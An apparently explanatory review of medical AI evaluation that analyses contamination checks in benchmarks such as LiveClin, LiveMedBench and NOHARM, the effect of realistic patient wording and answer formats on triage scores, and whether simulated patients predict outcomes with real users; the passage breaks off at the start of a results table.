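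The AI systems tended to score better on the 56 recent cases than on all 304, the opposite of what memorization would produce. But only a majority of the 56 appeared after the models' cutoffs, so Nori and colleagues' caption describing the group as "provably outside the training corpora" is an overstatement. The group is also so small that, for a system that gets about 80 percent right, the difference in scores between these cases and the other 248 has a margin of error of roughly 12 points either way. This result and the one for o1-preview make enormous inflation of scores on the conferences unlikely, but either study could easily have missed a difference of 5 points.

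Brodeur and colleagues used six held-out diagnostic cases, so it doesn't matter whether the cases postdate the models' training data. Models and doctors earned points for naming possible diagnoses, listing findings for and against each one, choosing a final diagnosis and proposing the next tests. The median score was 97 percent for o1-preview, 92 percent for GPT-4 and 74 percent for doctors using conventional resources. Recall of published answers probably doesn't explain the models' high scores.

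Six cases are too few to support a much stronger conclusion. The estimated lead over the doctors was 20.2 points, with an interval from −0.4 to 40.9. It is also impossible to calculate from these cases how much memorization inflates other scores, because the researchers had no matching set of public cases marked in the same way. The 97 percent might mean that o1-preview reasons well on cases it has not seen before, or that the six cases are easier than the conferences.

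### LiveClin and its half-yearly cases

Ordinary case reports are much more plentiful than conferences. In *LiveClin*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a test from open-access reports published in the first half of 2025, and they plan to replace all its cases every six months. A language model sorts the reports into 72 disease groups so that common specialties do not dominate the test. OpenAI's o3 then turns each report into a short opening scene and three to six multiple-choice questions, each with ten options.

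The questions follow the patient through the illness. One case begins with a 30-year-old woman whose knee has hurt for two years. The model has to interpret her X-ray, choose the next diagnostic step, identify the tumour from a tissue image and select chemotherapy. In later questions, the cancer has spread to her spine and then her lungs. A second copy of o3 criticizes the questions until they are accurate and hard enough, a third rejects flawed sets, and physicians check the rest. The finished test has 1,407 cases and 6,605 questions. A case counts as correct only if the model answers all of its questions correctly.

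Before building the full test, Wang and colleagues ran a pilot to test whether a case's date affects scores. They sampled reports from five half-year periods, from early 2023 to early 2025, and made 200 question sets for each. GPT-5 solved up to 45.0 percent of cases from before its knowledge cutoff, but its score was nearly 10 percentage points lower on cases from after it. The other models showed a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to both contamination, which raises scores on old cases, and outdated knowledge, which lowers scores on new ones.

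Part of the drop could be chance. With 200 cases in each period, the 95 percent interval for a fall from 45 to 35 percent runs from about zero to 19 points. The paper's phrase "as high as" suggests that 45.0 percent was GPT-5's score in its best earlier period, not its average. If its true accuracy had been 40 percent in each of three earlier periods, the best of the three scores would be about 43 percent on average. The lower figure is more reliable because GPT-5 scored 35.5 percent on the full test, which has seven times as many cases from early 2025, although the sampling was different.

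The scoring rule also makes the drop look larger. The full test averages 4.7 questions per case. If all the questions were equally hard and errors were independent, a model that answered 84 percent of questions correctly would get about 45 percent of cases entirely right, and one that answered 80 percent correctly would get about 35 percent. A 10-point drop in case scores may therefore reflect a drop of only 4 or 5 points in question accuracy.

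To save money, Wang and colleagues left physicians out of the pilot. This probably did little harm, because physicians in a separate check accepted 98.4 percent of the material that had passed all the automatic stages. Faulty questions could explain much of the drop only if they were concentrated among the newest cases, where o3's training might have covered less of the medicine it was checking.

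### LiveMedBench and its forum posts

*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) collects cases from four online medical communities, two in English and two in Chinese. On some, patients ask doctors for advice, and on others, clinicians consult each other. Every post dates from January 2023 or later and has a reply from a verified physician. Language models extract the patient's account, the question and the doctor's advice, and discard the case if published medical evidence contradicts the advice.

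The resulting set has 2,756 cases, each with the doctor's reply as the reference answer. Another model breaks each reply into about six criteria. For example, a response might earn points for identifying norovirus as the likely cause of an illness and lose points for suggesting antibiotics. GPT-4.1 grades the responses. The best of 38 models, GPT-5.2, earned 39.2 percent of the available points.

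Yan and colleagues also calculated each model's score on cases from after its cutoff, or after its release date if the developer had not disclosed a cutoff. Thirty-two of the 38 models scored lower on these later cases than on the full set. The largest drop was 3.99 points, for Kimi-K2, a Chinese open-weight model. Yan and colleagues write in their abstract that these results confirm "pervasive data contamination risks".

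The fall in scores for 32 of the 38 models is less decisive than it sounds. If each score were independently as likely to fall as rise, the chance of at least 32 falling would be about 1 in 80,000. But the scores are not independent, because the models answered many of the same questions. If posts from late 2025 happened to be harder than earlier ones, nearly all the scores would fall together, and the 38 results would be closer to one independent result.

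The size of the drop is hard to interpret for a different reason: the full set includes the later cases. Suppose a model scores *a* on the earlier cases and *b* on the later ones, which make up a share *f* of the total. Its score on the full set is (1 − *f*)*a* + *fb*, so the reported drop is

(1 − *f*)*a* + *fb* − *b* = (1 − *f*)(*a* − *b*)

If half the cases are later ones, a reported drop of 3.99 points means the model scored 8 points lower on the later cases than on the earlier ones. If a quarter are later, the difference is 5.3 points. Because each model has its own cutoff, the reported drops understate the real differences by varying amounts, so ranking the models by their drops can mislead. Comparing earlier and later cases directly would have avoided this.

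### Memorization, harder cases or newer medicine

The drops in both studies are probably real for at least some models, but memorization is only one possible cause. The newer cases may be harder, or they may require medical knowledge that did not exist when the model was trained. A model whose training data ended in 2024 cannot know about a 2025 change to a treatment guideline, however well it reasons. Such gaps in knowledge matter more for LiveClin than for the diagnostic conferences, since many LiveClin questions concern treatment and journals often publish a case report because something in it is new.

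The difficulty of LiveClin's cases varies from month to month. Wang and colleagues tested nine models on cases from July and August 2025. GPT-5 scored 36.8 percent in July and 34.1 percent in August. The other eight models also scored lower in August, by 2.5 to 2.8 points, which is oddly uniform given that their July scores ranged from 10.5 to 35.8 percent. Both months were after GPT-5's cutoff, so contamination cannot explain its fall. A change of nearly 3 points can therefore come from the cases alone, and many of the drops in LiveMedBench are about that size.

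Yan and colleagues tested the outdated-knowledge explanation by giving six models access to medical reference material while they answered cases from January 2026. The table shows each model's score as a percentage of the available points.

| Model | All cases | January 2026 cases | January 2026 cases with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 39.2 | 36.8 | 37.2 |
| Grok 4.1 | 28.3 | 24.2 | 27.4 |
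| Baichuan-M3 | 25.6 | 24.5 | 25.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 25.0 | 23.2 | 24.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 22.5 | 16.2 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 15.5 | 8.7 | 15.5 |

Retrieval restored all of the loss for Qwen3-14B, the smallest model, but only about a seventh of it for GPT-5.2. Missing knowledge may therefore account for most of the drop in some models and little of it in others. However, there are no figures for retrieval on the older cases, and it might have raised those scores by just as much. If so, the last column shows only that retrieval improves scores in general, not why the models did worse on the newer cases.

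Another of their results is also some evidence against the outdated-knowledge explanation. GPT-4.1 sorted the 100 worst answers from each of several leading models by type of error, and gaps in knowledge accounted for at most about 8 percent. Far more often, the model had ignored details about the patient or applied a guideline too rigidly. But these were the worst answers from all periods, so they may not explain a drop of a few points on the latest cases.

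### A design that could tell them apart

Testing models with different training cutoffs on the same cases would control for differences in difficulty. Suppose one model's training data ends in December 2023 and another's in December 2024. If cases from 2024 are harder than those from 2023, both models should do worse on them. If the first model's score falls by 10 points and the second's by 2, the 8-point difference is associated with having training data from 2024. But that data contains both the cases and the year's new medical knowledge, so either or both could explain the difference.

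To separate the two, researchers would need cases from the same periods that nobody had published. They could take these from hospital records, matched to the published cases by disease and by the kind of question. An unpublished patient from 2024 may call for the same new knowledge as a published one, but no model can have memorized the case. The results might look like this:

| Invented results | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff | Fall |
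|---|---|---|---|
| Published cases | 80% | 68% | 12 points |
| Unpublished cases | 70% | 66% | 4 points |

The 4-point fall on unpublished cases reflects harder cases or newer medicine. If those factors lower scores on published cases equally, the other 8 points lost there measure the advantage of having trained on a case. That assumption is weak because journals, unlike hospitals, choose patients for their novelty. Researchers could reduce the problem by using only cases whose diagnosis and treatment had been settled for years. If scores on those cases also fell after the cutoff, outdated knowledge would be an unlikely cause.

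For an even cleaner test, the owners of a new set of cases could publish a random subset, keep the rest secret, and wait for developers to train new models. On average, the public and secret cases would be equally hard and need equally recent knowledge, so a model that did better on the public ones by more than chance would almost certainly have benefited from their release. The drawback is the wait, which could be a year or more.

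### Two systems that cheated on purpose

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) already use most of this arrangement in *First, do NOHARM*, a benchmark that tests whether a model's medical advice could harm patients. They have released 30 percent of the cases and keep the other 70 percent private.

The cases began as electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care in 2023 and 2024. In these, a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient, and the specialist replies after reading the chart, without seeing the patient. Three physicians sampled from 4,356 such exchanges and picked 149 candidates. To protect the patients' identities, they rewrote each one by hand, adding, removing or changing details such as the exact age, laboratory values and medication list, while trying to preserve the clinical problem. Specialists then reviewed the cases and, for 61 percent, made small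 changes to the recommendations or added missing information.

The final test has 100 of these altered cases, ten from each of ten specialties. For every case, specialists also approved ten variants with changes that should not affect the advice, such as an extra item in the medical history. That makes 1,100 test items. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions by how much good or harm each would do. A model loses marks for recommending a harmful action or omitting a necessary one.

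Comparing scores on the public and private parts of the set can reveal contamination. To learn what contamination would look like, Wu and colleagues built two deliberately contaminated systems. They put the public cases and the experts' recommendations into the instructions for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, and they trained a small open medical model, MedGemma 1.5 4B, on 330 examples, the number of items that 30 cases and their variants would provide. Both systems scored almost perfectly on the public part and clearly lower on the private part, which neither had access to. None of the models the team was evaluating showed this pattern.

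This demonstration is a useful control, comparable to running a laboratory test on a sample known to be positive. Previous studies mostly lacked one. It shows that the comparison detects a system that has thoroughly learned the answers, and suggests that learning the public answers does not reveal the private ones.

If a model had seen the public cases only once or twice in training, among trillions of other words, the exposure would be much harder to detect, because it might raise the model's score on those cases by only a few points. If a model's score varied from case to case with a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between 30 public and 70 private cases would have a margin of about 9 points either way. The variants would not narrow this margin much, because a model tends to score similarly on all versions of a case.

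Wu and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.95 between the models' scores on the public and private cases. The models therefore rank in nearly the same order on both, but this is not evidence against contamination. If every model gained 10 points on the public cases from having read them, the correlation would be exactly the same, so the average gap between the two scores is a better check.

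It is also early to expect a gap. The team released the public cases on June 16, 2026, and ran its main tests in May and June. Models finished before the release could not have trained on those cases, so their scores are more useful as a baseline. If these models average 2 points higher on the public part, that part is probably a little easier, and testers can subtract the 2 points when they examine later models. Because every model faces the same cases, this correction would also remove much of the noise and let testers detect a gap smaller than 9 points.

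### What secrecy costs

Anyone can check a public test item for errors. CUPCase's faulty reference answer for the woman with a urinary parasite is easy to find because both the test and the article are open. A similar mistake in a secret case could lower the score of every model that answered correctly, and nobody outside the team would know.

Releasing a sample helps with this. Outside doctors can read NOHARM's 30 public cases and the experts' ratings, and use them to judge the rest. That works well only if the public cases are typical. Even if the team had chosen the 30 at random and outsiders found no faults in them, as many as 8 of the other 70 could still be faulty at 95 percent confidence. The six secret diagnostic cases have no public sample, though Brodeur and colleagues tell researchers whom to contact for access.

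Keeping the cases secret also lets their owners control who takes the test. A hospital cannot test a new model on NOHARM's private cases without the owners' help. Each use also makes the cases a little less secret, because testing a commercial model usually means sending the text to the company that runs it. Wu and colleagues asked the makers of clinical search tools for connections that would not store any data, but outsiders have to trust that the companies complied, just as they have to trust the team's account of the cases.

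LiveClin publishes each public test set in full and replaces it every six months. Outsiders can check the cases, but developers can train on them as soon as they appear, which makes the set less reliable as a test on unseen cases. Wang and colleagues put the cost of each update at $53,500, most of it for the quality check. They also keep a private monthly test to catch developers who tune their models to the public one.

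Secret cases can remain in use for much longer, so they can become outdated. The six diagnostic cases come from a 1994 study of computer programs, and models earn part of their score by proposing the next tests. Doctors now have scans and blood tests that were rare or unavailable then. Without access to the cases and the scoring guide, outsiders cannot tell whether a model would lose marks for suggesting these newer tests.

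## Whether more realistic cases change the measured result

A held-out case can be new to every model and still read nothing like a message from a patient. In comparisons so far, models have sometimes done worse on realistic cases, as critics of vignettes often expect, and sometimes better. These results are hard to interpret because replacing invented cases with real ones usually changes both the mix of illnesses and the wording, and sometimes also the form of the answer and the scoring.

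### Brunswik's representative design

In the 1950s the psychologist Egon Brunswik argued that researchers should sample their test situations from the situations they want their results to apply to, an approach he called representative design. People often have to infer something hidden, such as how ill a person is, from clues that are only loosely related to it, and in real life those clues tend to occur in certain combinations. *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes* (Kopka, Napierala and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of chest pain with shortness of breath, which most likely means a heart attack in an 85-year-old and a panic attack in a 20-year-old.

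A systematic design varies the clues independently of one another, which breaks these connections. Suppose 100 people message a chatbot about chest pain. Of the 20 who are old, 10 are having an emergency, and of the 80 who are young, 2 are. A crude program that sends every old person to hospital and no young person would be right in 88 cases. Suppose a tester then writes 100 vignettes in which half the patients are old and half of each age group are emergencies. The same program would be right in 50 cases.

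The 88 figure is the better estimate of how often the program would be right in use, while the 50 figure is more useful for checking whether the program uses any information besides age. Kopka and colleagues accept that results from natural cases are harder to explain.

### Forty-five posts from a medical forum

Kopka and colleagues wanted cases from people deciding whether to see a doctor, so they used posts from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified physicians answer medical questions. They randomly selected 45 posts from two weeks in June 2023, using quotas to match the proportions in which people enter different complaints into symptom checkers, the apps and websites that recommend a level of care. They corrected typing errors and standardized units but otherwise left the posts as written. Two physicians then agreed on whether each person needed emergency care, non-emergency care or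 only self-care.

The sample represents a narrower group than the forum's users. The researchers first removed posts of more than 1,000 characters. They then read 526 posts and rejected 423 for reasons such as a previous visit to a doctor, blood results, the need for a photograph or too little detail. The test therefore leaves out people who wrote long posts or had already seen a doctor about their problem, though such people might well ask a chatbot for help.

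For comparison, the researchers used 45 vignettes published by Semigran and colleagues in 2015 and reused in many later studies. One describes a 67-year-old woman with chronic lung disease and gives her smoking history in pack-years. In November 2023, the researchers tested five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, on both sets. These models are long out of date, so their scores are now useful mainly as evidence about the cases.

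The models were right on 57.8 percent of the vignettes and 67.6 percent of the posts (odds ratio 1.52). The scores of 12 symptom checkers rose from 48.9 to 67.8 percent (odds ratio 2.00). Members of the public scored about the same on both sets, at 60.9 and 62.4 percent.

### How much of the gain came from the mix of cases

The two sets contain very different proportions of emergencies. Kopka and Feufel (2024), in *Statistical refinement of patient-centered case vignettes for digital health research*, confirm that only two of the 45 posts were emergencies. The other numbers in the table follow from the published averages.

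| | Emergency | Non-emergency | Self-care | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of vignettes | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| Language models' accuracy on them | 66.7% | 88.0% | 18.7% | 57.8% |
| Number of posts | 2 | 30 | 13 | 45 |
| Language models' accuracy on them | 50.0% | 95.3% | 6.2% | 67.6% |

If the models had kept their accuracy on each kind of vignette, but the vignettes had come in the same proportions as the posts, they would have scored

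(2 × 66.7 + 30 × 88.0 + 13 × 18.7) / 45 = 67.0 percent

That is almost exactly what they scored on the posts, so the mix of cases can account for nearly all of the gain. A program that always recommended a non-urgent doctor's visit would have improved even more, from 33.3 to 66.7 percent.

The wording may still have had an effect that doesn't show in the average. Compared with the vignettes, the models scored 7 points higher on non-emergency posts and 13 points lower on self-care posts, which roughly cancel out. Kopka and Feufel report that nine posts were not solved by any model. All nine must have been self-care posts, because the models gave only four correct answers in total on that group. Perhaps a worried person's own words made the models more cautious. But the wording is only one possible cause, because the posts also described different complaints from the vignettes, and the physicians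 may have found the posts' urgency harder to judge.

For the symptom checkers, the same calculation predicts 52.0 percent, far below the 67.8 percent they scored. Realism is again only one possible reason for the gap. The old vignette results came from a 2020 dataset, and two students entered the new posts between October 2023 and January 2024, so the apps had three years to improve in between. The researchers also counted an app as correct if either student got the right answer from it.

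The rankings changed too. Drugs.com fell from first among the symptom checkers to joint seventh, and NHS 111 rose from eighth to joint first. Among the language models, GPT-4 stayed first while Llama 2 rose from last to second. However, the published scores imply that the five models all got between 29 and 32 of the 45 posts right, so a different sample of posts could easily have produced a different order.

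### The same illness in a patient's words

Measuring the effect of wording requires keeping the patient the same and changing only how the story is told. Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, had a language model retell 1,000 American medical exam questions in three voices: a clinician, a patient worried about money and work, and a patient who talks about family and tradition and describes symptoms in metaphors. Three physicians read 300 of the retellings and found no missing or altered facts.

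Twelve open-weight models answered 63.5 percent of the questions correctly in the clinician's version and about 54 percent in the patients' versions. In one case, a patient with Pick's disease, a form of dementia, denies seeing "phantoms or spirits that are not there", which the clinical version states as "no hallucinations". Eight of 11 models chose Pick's disease when given the clinical version, but eight of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which typically causes visual hallucinations, when given the patient's version, as if the patient had reported seeing spirits.

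Besides differing in style, the patients' versions were over twice as long, and most added a detail that could matter medically, such as a home remedy. But in 84 of the versions about money and work, the generator had also attached the full original question, and accuracy was still 6.8 points lower than in the clinician's version. Missing facts cannot explain that gap, though the extra story may have distracted the models. When each model first rewrote the patient's account as a clinical vignette before answering from it, the gap shrank by about half. The models' answers to the patients' versions therefore seem to understate their medical knowledge.

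It is less clear whether real patients would cause the same drop. A language model wrote the patients' accounts, and the physicians rated the clinician's version as the most realistic of the three. The largest model tested had 24 billion parameters, and stronger models may perform better on patients' language.

### The ChatGPT Health test and its reviewers

The best-known dispute about realism concerns a test in which Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health 60 vignettes in 16 versions each. The tool under-triaged 52 percent of emergencies, but that figure comes from only 64 responses to the four vignettes about asthma and ketoacidosis.

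Every message followed a template that required the tool to use only the information in the message and to give an explanation of at most 150 words, a letter from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency room now) and a confidence percentage. The tool had to choose a letter even if it would normally have asked questions first.

*Nature Medicine*'s reviewers raised many of the objections that critics made later, and the journal published their reports with the replies. One reviewer wrote that nobody had checked the vignettes against the long, unstructured messages that consumers send, and that people in a true emergency would be more likely to call an ambulance. Another said the prompts were unlike anything a patient would write, suggested letting the tool answer freely, and worried that a major claim was based on four emergency vignettes.

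Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that they needed standard wording to isolate the effects of a relative's remark or the patient's race, and that letter answers made the scoring reproducible. They acknowledged that they had tried no other prompt and added the forced choice to the paper's limitations. They also argued that 52 percent was probably a lower bound on the tool's error rate with real users, because they consider tidy vignettes an easy test.

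That argument rests on the assumption that the tool makes fewer mistakes when it has more complete information. In these emergencies, it under-triaged in 56 percent of responses when the vignette included measurements and 47 percent when it did not. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it does not support the assumption.

In response to the concern about four vignettes, the researchers added the textbook emergencies described earlier, such as stroke, and the tool got all of them right. Ramaswamy says in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) that the tool struggles where "the danger is not immediately obvious". The reviewer concluded instead that the tool handles emergencies better than the paper had first suggested. Both interpretations fit the results, but two subtle illnesses are too few to establish a general weakness.

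OpenAI objected to the study's use of a single exchange. According to Medical Economics, a spokesperson said that the company built the tool for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that the study did not reflect how people typically use it.

### Natural messages on new scenarios

Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested how much the format mattered, but they used other models because ChatGPT Health was not available in their region. Their first study used 17 new scenarios that language models had written under a physician's direction. Five models chose the right urgency 63.6 percent of the time under a template like the original. Their accuracy rose to 70.1 percent, a gain of 6.4 points before rounding, when they received messages in a patient's style and could answer freely.

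Answer format had the largest effect in an asthma emergency. The researchers gave each model the same description 50 times, asking it to choose a lettered option in 25 runs and to answer in its own words in the other 25. When choosing a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. All three recommended it every time when answering in their own words. Two Claude models correctly recommended it every time in both formats.

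This shows that forcing a model to answer with a letter can produce a failure, but it does not explain the average gain. About four-fifths of that gain came from the two Claude models, which the choice of letters had not affected on the asthma case. The comparison removed the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's message) along with the answer format. An earlier version of the paper presented natural interaction as a way to rescue triage performance, but the researchers now say the evidence does not support this as a general claim.

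### Rewriting the original vignettes

Their second study used one of the 16 versions of each original vignette and changed the wording and the answer format separately. A language model rewrote each vignette as a patient's message that was meant to keep the same facts. A physician compared the 60 rewrites with the originals and found that eight had changed the content or the urgency, for example by softening a warning sign, so the team replaced them.

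Six models then answered either with a letter or in free text. Two language models acted as judges and converted each free-text answer to a letter.

| Wording | Answer | Accuracy on all 60 vignettes | Under-triage on the four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

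Patients' wording did little harm by itself. When the models had to answer with a letter, patients' wording raised accuracy by 2.6 points, though the number of responses that under-triaged an emergency rose from 8 to 10 out of 48. The answer format mattered more. With patients' wording, free-form answers scored 5.7 points lower than letter answers, and under-triage of emergencies rose from 21 to 50 percent.

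This is the opposite of the first study's result, where free answers did better. In that study's asthma case, the models plainly told the patient to go to an emergency department, so the judges could easily convert the advice to a D. Advice on the original vignettes was more conditional.

The accuracy figures need some caution because a difference of 3 points corresponds to fewer than two of the 60 vignettes. The significance tests also treated six models' answers to the same vignette as independent evidence, although different models often get the same vignettes wrong. The p-values for comparing patients' wording with the exact prompt, each reported as 0.02, are therefore probably too low.

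The letter formats also differed slightly. The original template asked for an explanation and a confidence level, whereas the natural message asked for only one letter. Some of the 2.6-point gain could come from that change.

### How free answers become letters

Some of the extra under-triage in free text comes from the scoring. When the ketoacidosis vignette had no measurements, the models typically wrote that the symptoms looked like ketoacidosis and told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, see someone that day, and go to an emergency department if the readings were high or checking was impossible. The four-letter scale has nothing between "within 24–48 hours" and "now". The judges had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so they often recorded this advice as C, the less urgent of the two.

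The judges sometimes scored the same answers differently. Six models gave free-text answers to the original wording of this vignette. One judge found that one of the six sent the patient to an emergency department, and the other found that five did. Across all four emergency vignettes in this format, the under-triage rate for the same answers was 46 percent according to one judge and 25 percent according to the other.

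It is harder to tell how much each cause contributed to the increase from 21 to 50 percent. The models gave their letters and free answers in separate responses, so their advice may also have differed, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge. A tester could separate the causes by asking each model to choose a letter for the advice it had just written.

People may also disagree about whether the free answers were unsafe. A physician on the team reviewed two answers to these emergency vignettes and considered both appropriate, but Ramaswamy and colleagues say that even mild ketoacidosis is an emergency by definition. A patient who followed the advice fully would reach hospital the same day if the readings were high, but one who remembered only "get seen today" might book an afternoon appointment. A test with fixed messages cannot show which of these a patient would do.

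The vignettes add to the difficulty. The original team made the versions without measurements by removing the results and keeping the same reference answer. But someone who knows they have type 1 diabetes would normally have a glucose reading at hand. A more realistic patient without a reading would be someone with undiagnosed diabetes, which is a different case and may need a different reference answer.

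Fraile Navarro and colleagues looked for the point at which the answer format affects three small open-weight models. They trained simple classifiers to identify emergency vignettes from a model's internal activity. The classifiers were almost perfect when they used activity from the patient's description, whether the prompt asked for an answer letter or a free answer. They were less accurate when they used activity from just before the model produced a letter.

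The format therefore seems to affect accuracy mainly when the model turns the case into an answer. The evidence is indirect, since a model may not use all the information that a classifier can find. With natural messages, free answers raised accuracy by 17 points in the smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, but lowered it by 10 points in Gemma 3 12B.

### What remains of the 52 percent

The replication's 17 percent does not contradict the original 52 percent, because the original figure covers all 16 versions of the four vignettes and the replication used one version of each. On those four versions, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one patient. On the same version of all 60 vignettes, it scored 80.0 percent, close to the other models' average of 81.8 percent.

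Fraile Navarro and colleagues also ran two models on all 16 versions of the two emergency vignettes without measurements, using the original prompt. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time, but Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 16 of 32 responses and did worse when a relative had made a reassuring remark. Another leading model can therefore fail about half the time, at least on these two vignettes.

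The asthma vignette with measurements is the strongest evidence against ChatGPT Health itself. The patient had low oxygen, a reduced peak flow and slightly raised carbon dioxide, which together suggest that breathing may soon fail. The tool under-triaged 13 of the 16 versions. The six other models received one of those versions with the same prompt, and all 12 of their responses advised going to an emergency department. So the prompt did not prevent a capable model from giving the right answer. According to the original study's log, the tool ran on GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, which may explain the difference. But neither team tested what ChatGPT Health would advise in its own words.

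Another finding, which does not depend on letters or judges, concerns the banner with a crisis line's number that ChatGPT Health can show when a user mentions suicide. One vignette described a person with suicidal thoughts who had considered a method. The banner appeared in all 16 versions without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with normal results added. Ramaswamy and colleagues then tested seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, each with and without measurements, and the banner appeared for only 4 of the 14 vignettes. Few people would include blood results in such a message, but normal results are no reason to withhold a crisis number.

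### Synthetic and real pathology reports

Disagreement about the right answer, which is part of the dispute over triage, is less of a problem when the task is to copy facts from a document. *Agent-based large language model system for extracting structured data* (Hart and Bergamaschi, 2026) tested how well seven models could transfer details from breast cancer pathology reports to database fields. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was 99.0 percent accurate on 864 synthetic test cases, but it correctly extracted only 87.7 percent of the 6,651 entries that experts had marked in 90 real reports. The paper calls this difference a "reality gap", which ranged from 11.3 to 32.0 percentage points across the seven models.

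These gaps compare accuracy on synthetic cases with recall on real ones. Accuracy gives a model credit for leaving a field blank when the report does not mention it, whereas recall counts only the entries that are present. Suppose that 60 items are present in a set of reports and 40 are absent. A model finds 48 of the 60 and correctly leaves all 40 others blank. On the same data, its scores are

accuracy = (48 + 40) / 100 = 88 percent

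recall = 48 / 60 = 80 percent

An 8-point gap appears although neither the model nor the reports have changed.

Hart and Bergamaschi state which measure they used for each set. They could not calculate accuracy on the real reports because the experts had marked only the items that were present. But they also report recall for the synthetic cases, which they call sensitivity, so the two sets can be compared on the same measure.

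| Model | Synthetic accuracy | Synthetic recall | Real recall | Gap in recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.0% | 97.8% | 87.7% | 10.1 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 97.2% | 95.1% | 77.6% | 17.5 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.8% | 90.2% | 61.8% | 28.4 points |

Most of the gap remains, so the models found much less in the real reports. But the task changed along with the realism of the text. The published examples of synthetic cases are short fragments about a single field, and one includes "At least:. nan. Found number 8", which looks like stray output from a computer program. The real reports averaged 74 marked entries each. More natural synthetic reports, as long as the real ones, might have produced a smaller gap.

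The seven models ranked in the same order on the synthetic cases as on the real reports, so a hospital choosing among them would have picked Gemini 2.5 Pro on either test. But the model missed 12 percent of the entries in the real reports, while a hospital using the synthetic cases would have expected it to miss about 2 percent.

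## Whether simulated patients predict what happens with real people

Testers who want to include the back-and-forth with a patient, which fixed messages leave out, usually have a language model play the patient. The most direct check so far suggests that results with these simulated patients poorly predict how real people will fare with the models being tested.

### How a simulated patient works

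The model that plays the patient receives a case file, which is hidden from the tested model, and rules for its replies, such as answering only the questions asked and using everyday words. The two models exchange messages until the tested model gives a diagnosis or advice. A third model or a person then grades the result.

The rules also have to cover questions that the file does not answer. In *Doctorina MedBench* (2026), the simulated patient answers such questions by saying that it is unsure, that the information is unavailable, or that the answer is no. A negative answer can mislead the tested model. If the file on the young woman with ketoacidosis doesn't mention vomiting and the simulated patient denies vomiting, the model receives a finding that nobody recorded. The gatekeeper in Microsoft's benchmark fills such gaps with invented results.

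In *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025) introduced CRAFT-MD, a widely copied test that uses simulated patients. They turned 2,000 vignettes, most of them from American licensing exam questions, into conversations. They estimate that CRAFT-MD can run 10,000 conversations in two or three days, with another 15 or 16 hours for experts to check the results. With people, they estimate about 500 hours for playing the patients and 650 for expert evaluation. Simulating the patients saves the 500 hours of acting, but much of the saving in expert time comes from checking only a sample, which testers could also do with human actors.

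Conversation made the test much harder. GPT-4 picked the right diagnosis from four options for 82.0 percent of the vignettes when it read the full text, but only 62.7 percent when it questioned the simulated patient. Without the options, its accuracy was 48.6 percent with the full text and 26.4 percent in conversation. Johri and colleagues also condensed each conversation into one paragraph and gave that to GPT-4. With four options, its accuracy rose to 66.9 percent, so about 4 of the 19 percentage points lost in conversation came from having the facts scattered across many messages. Most of the other 15 probably came from facts that the model never drew out or that became less precise in everyday language.

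GPT-4 is now several generations old, but the experiment is still good evidence that a model can score well on complete vignettes even if it questions patients poorly. The experiment can't show whether real people are easier or harder to question than simulated ones, because no people played the patients.

### What 1,298 people did with three chatbots

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models with people and with simulated users. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache, which is a sign of bleeding around the brain. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario might involve.

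The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions behind the choice. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group.

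When the models received a whole scenario directly, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time and chose the right care 56.3 percent of the time. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right care in less than 44.2 percent. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies a success rate of at most about 48 percent. The two groups chose the right care about equally often.

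In a summary for the public, Bean and colleagues write that people are "better off using online searches or their own judgment". That is fair for identifying the illness, but the results show no advantage either way for choosing care.

Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out information needed to identify the condition, and in nine of those the participant never mentioned any further symptoms. Two people with the headache scenario sent GPT-4o similar messages about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

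The models still mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 percent of conversations, about twice as often as participants named one in their answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34 percent of these were correct. Participants were hardly better at picking out the right ones, since 38.7 percent of the conditions they listed were correct.

### Three hundred simulated users

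Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, using a prompt adapted from CRAFT-MD. The prompt instructed GPT-4o to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, use everyday language and not invent symptoms. After consulting one of the three models, GPT-4o answered the same two questions as the participants. The researchers ran each scenario ten times with each model, for a total of 300 conversations.

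| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right care |
|---|---|---|
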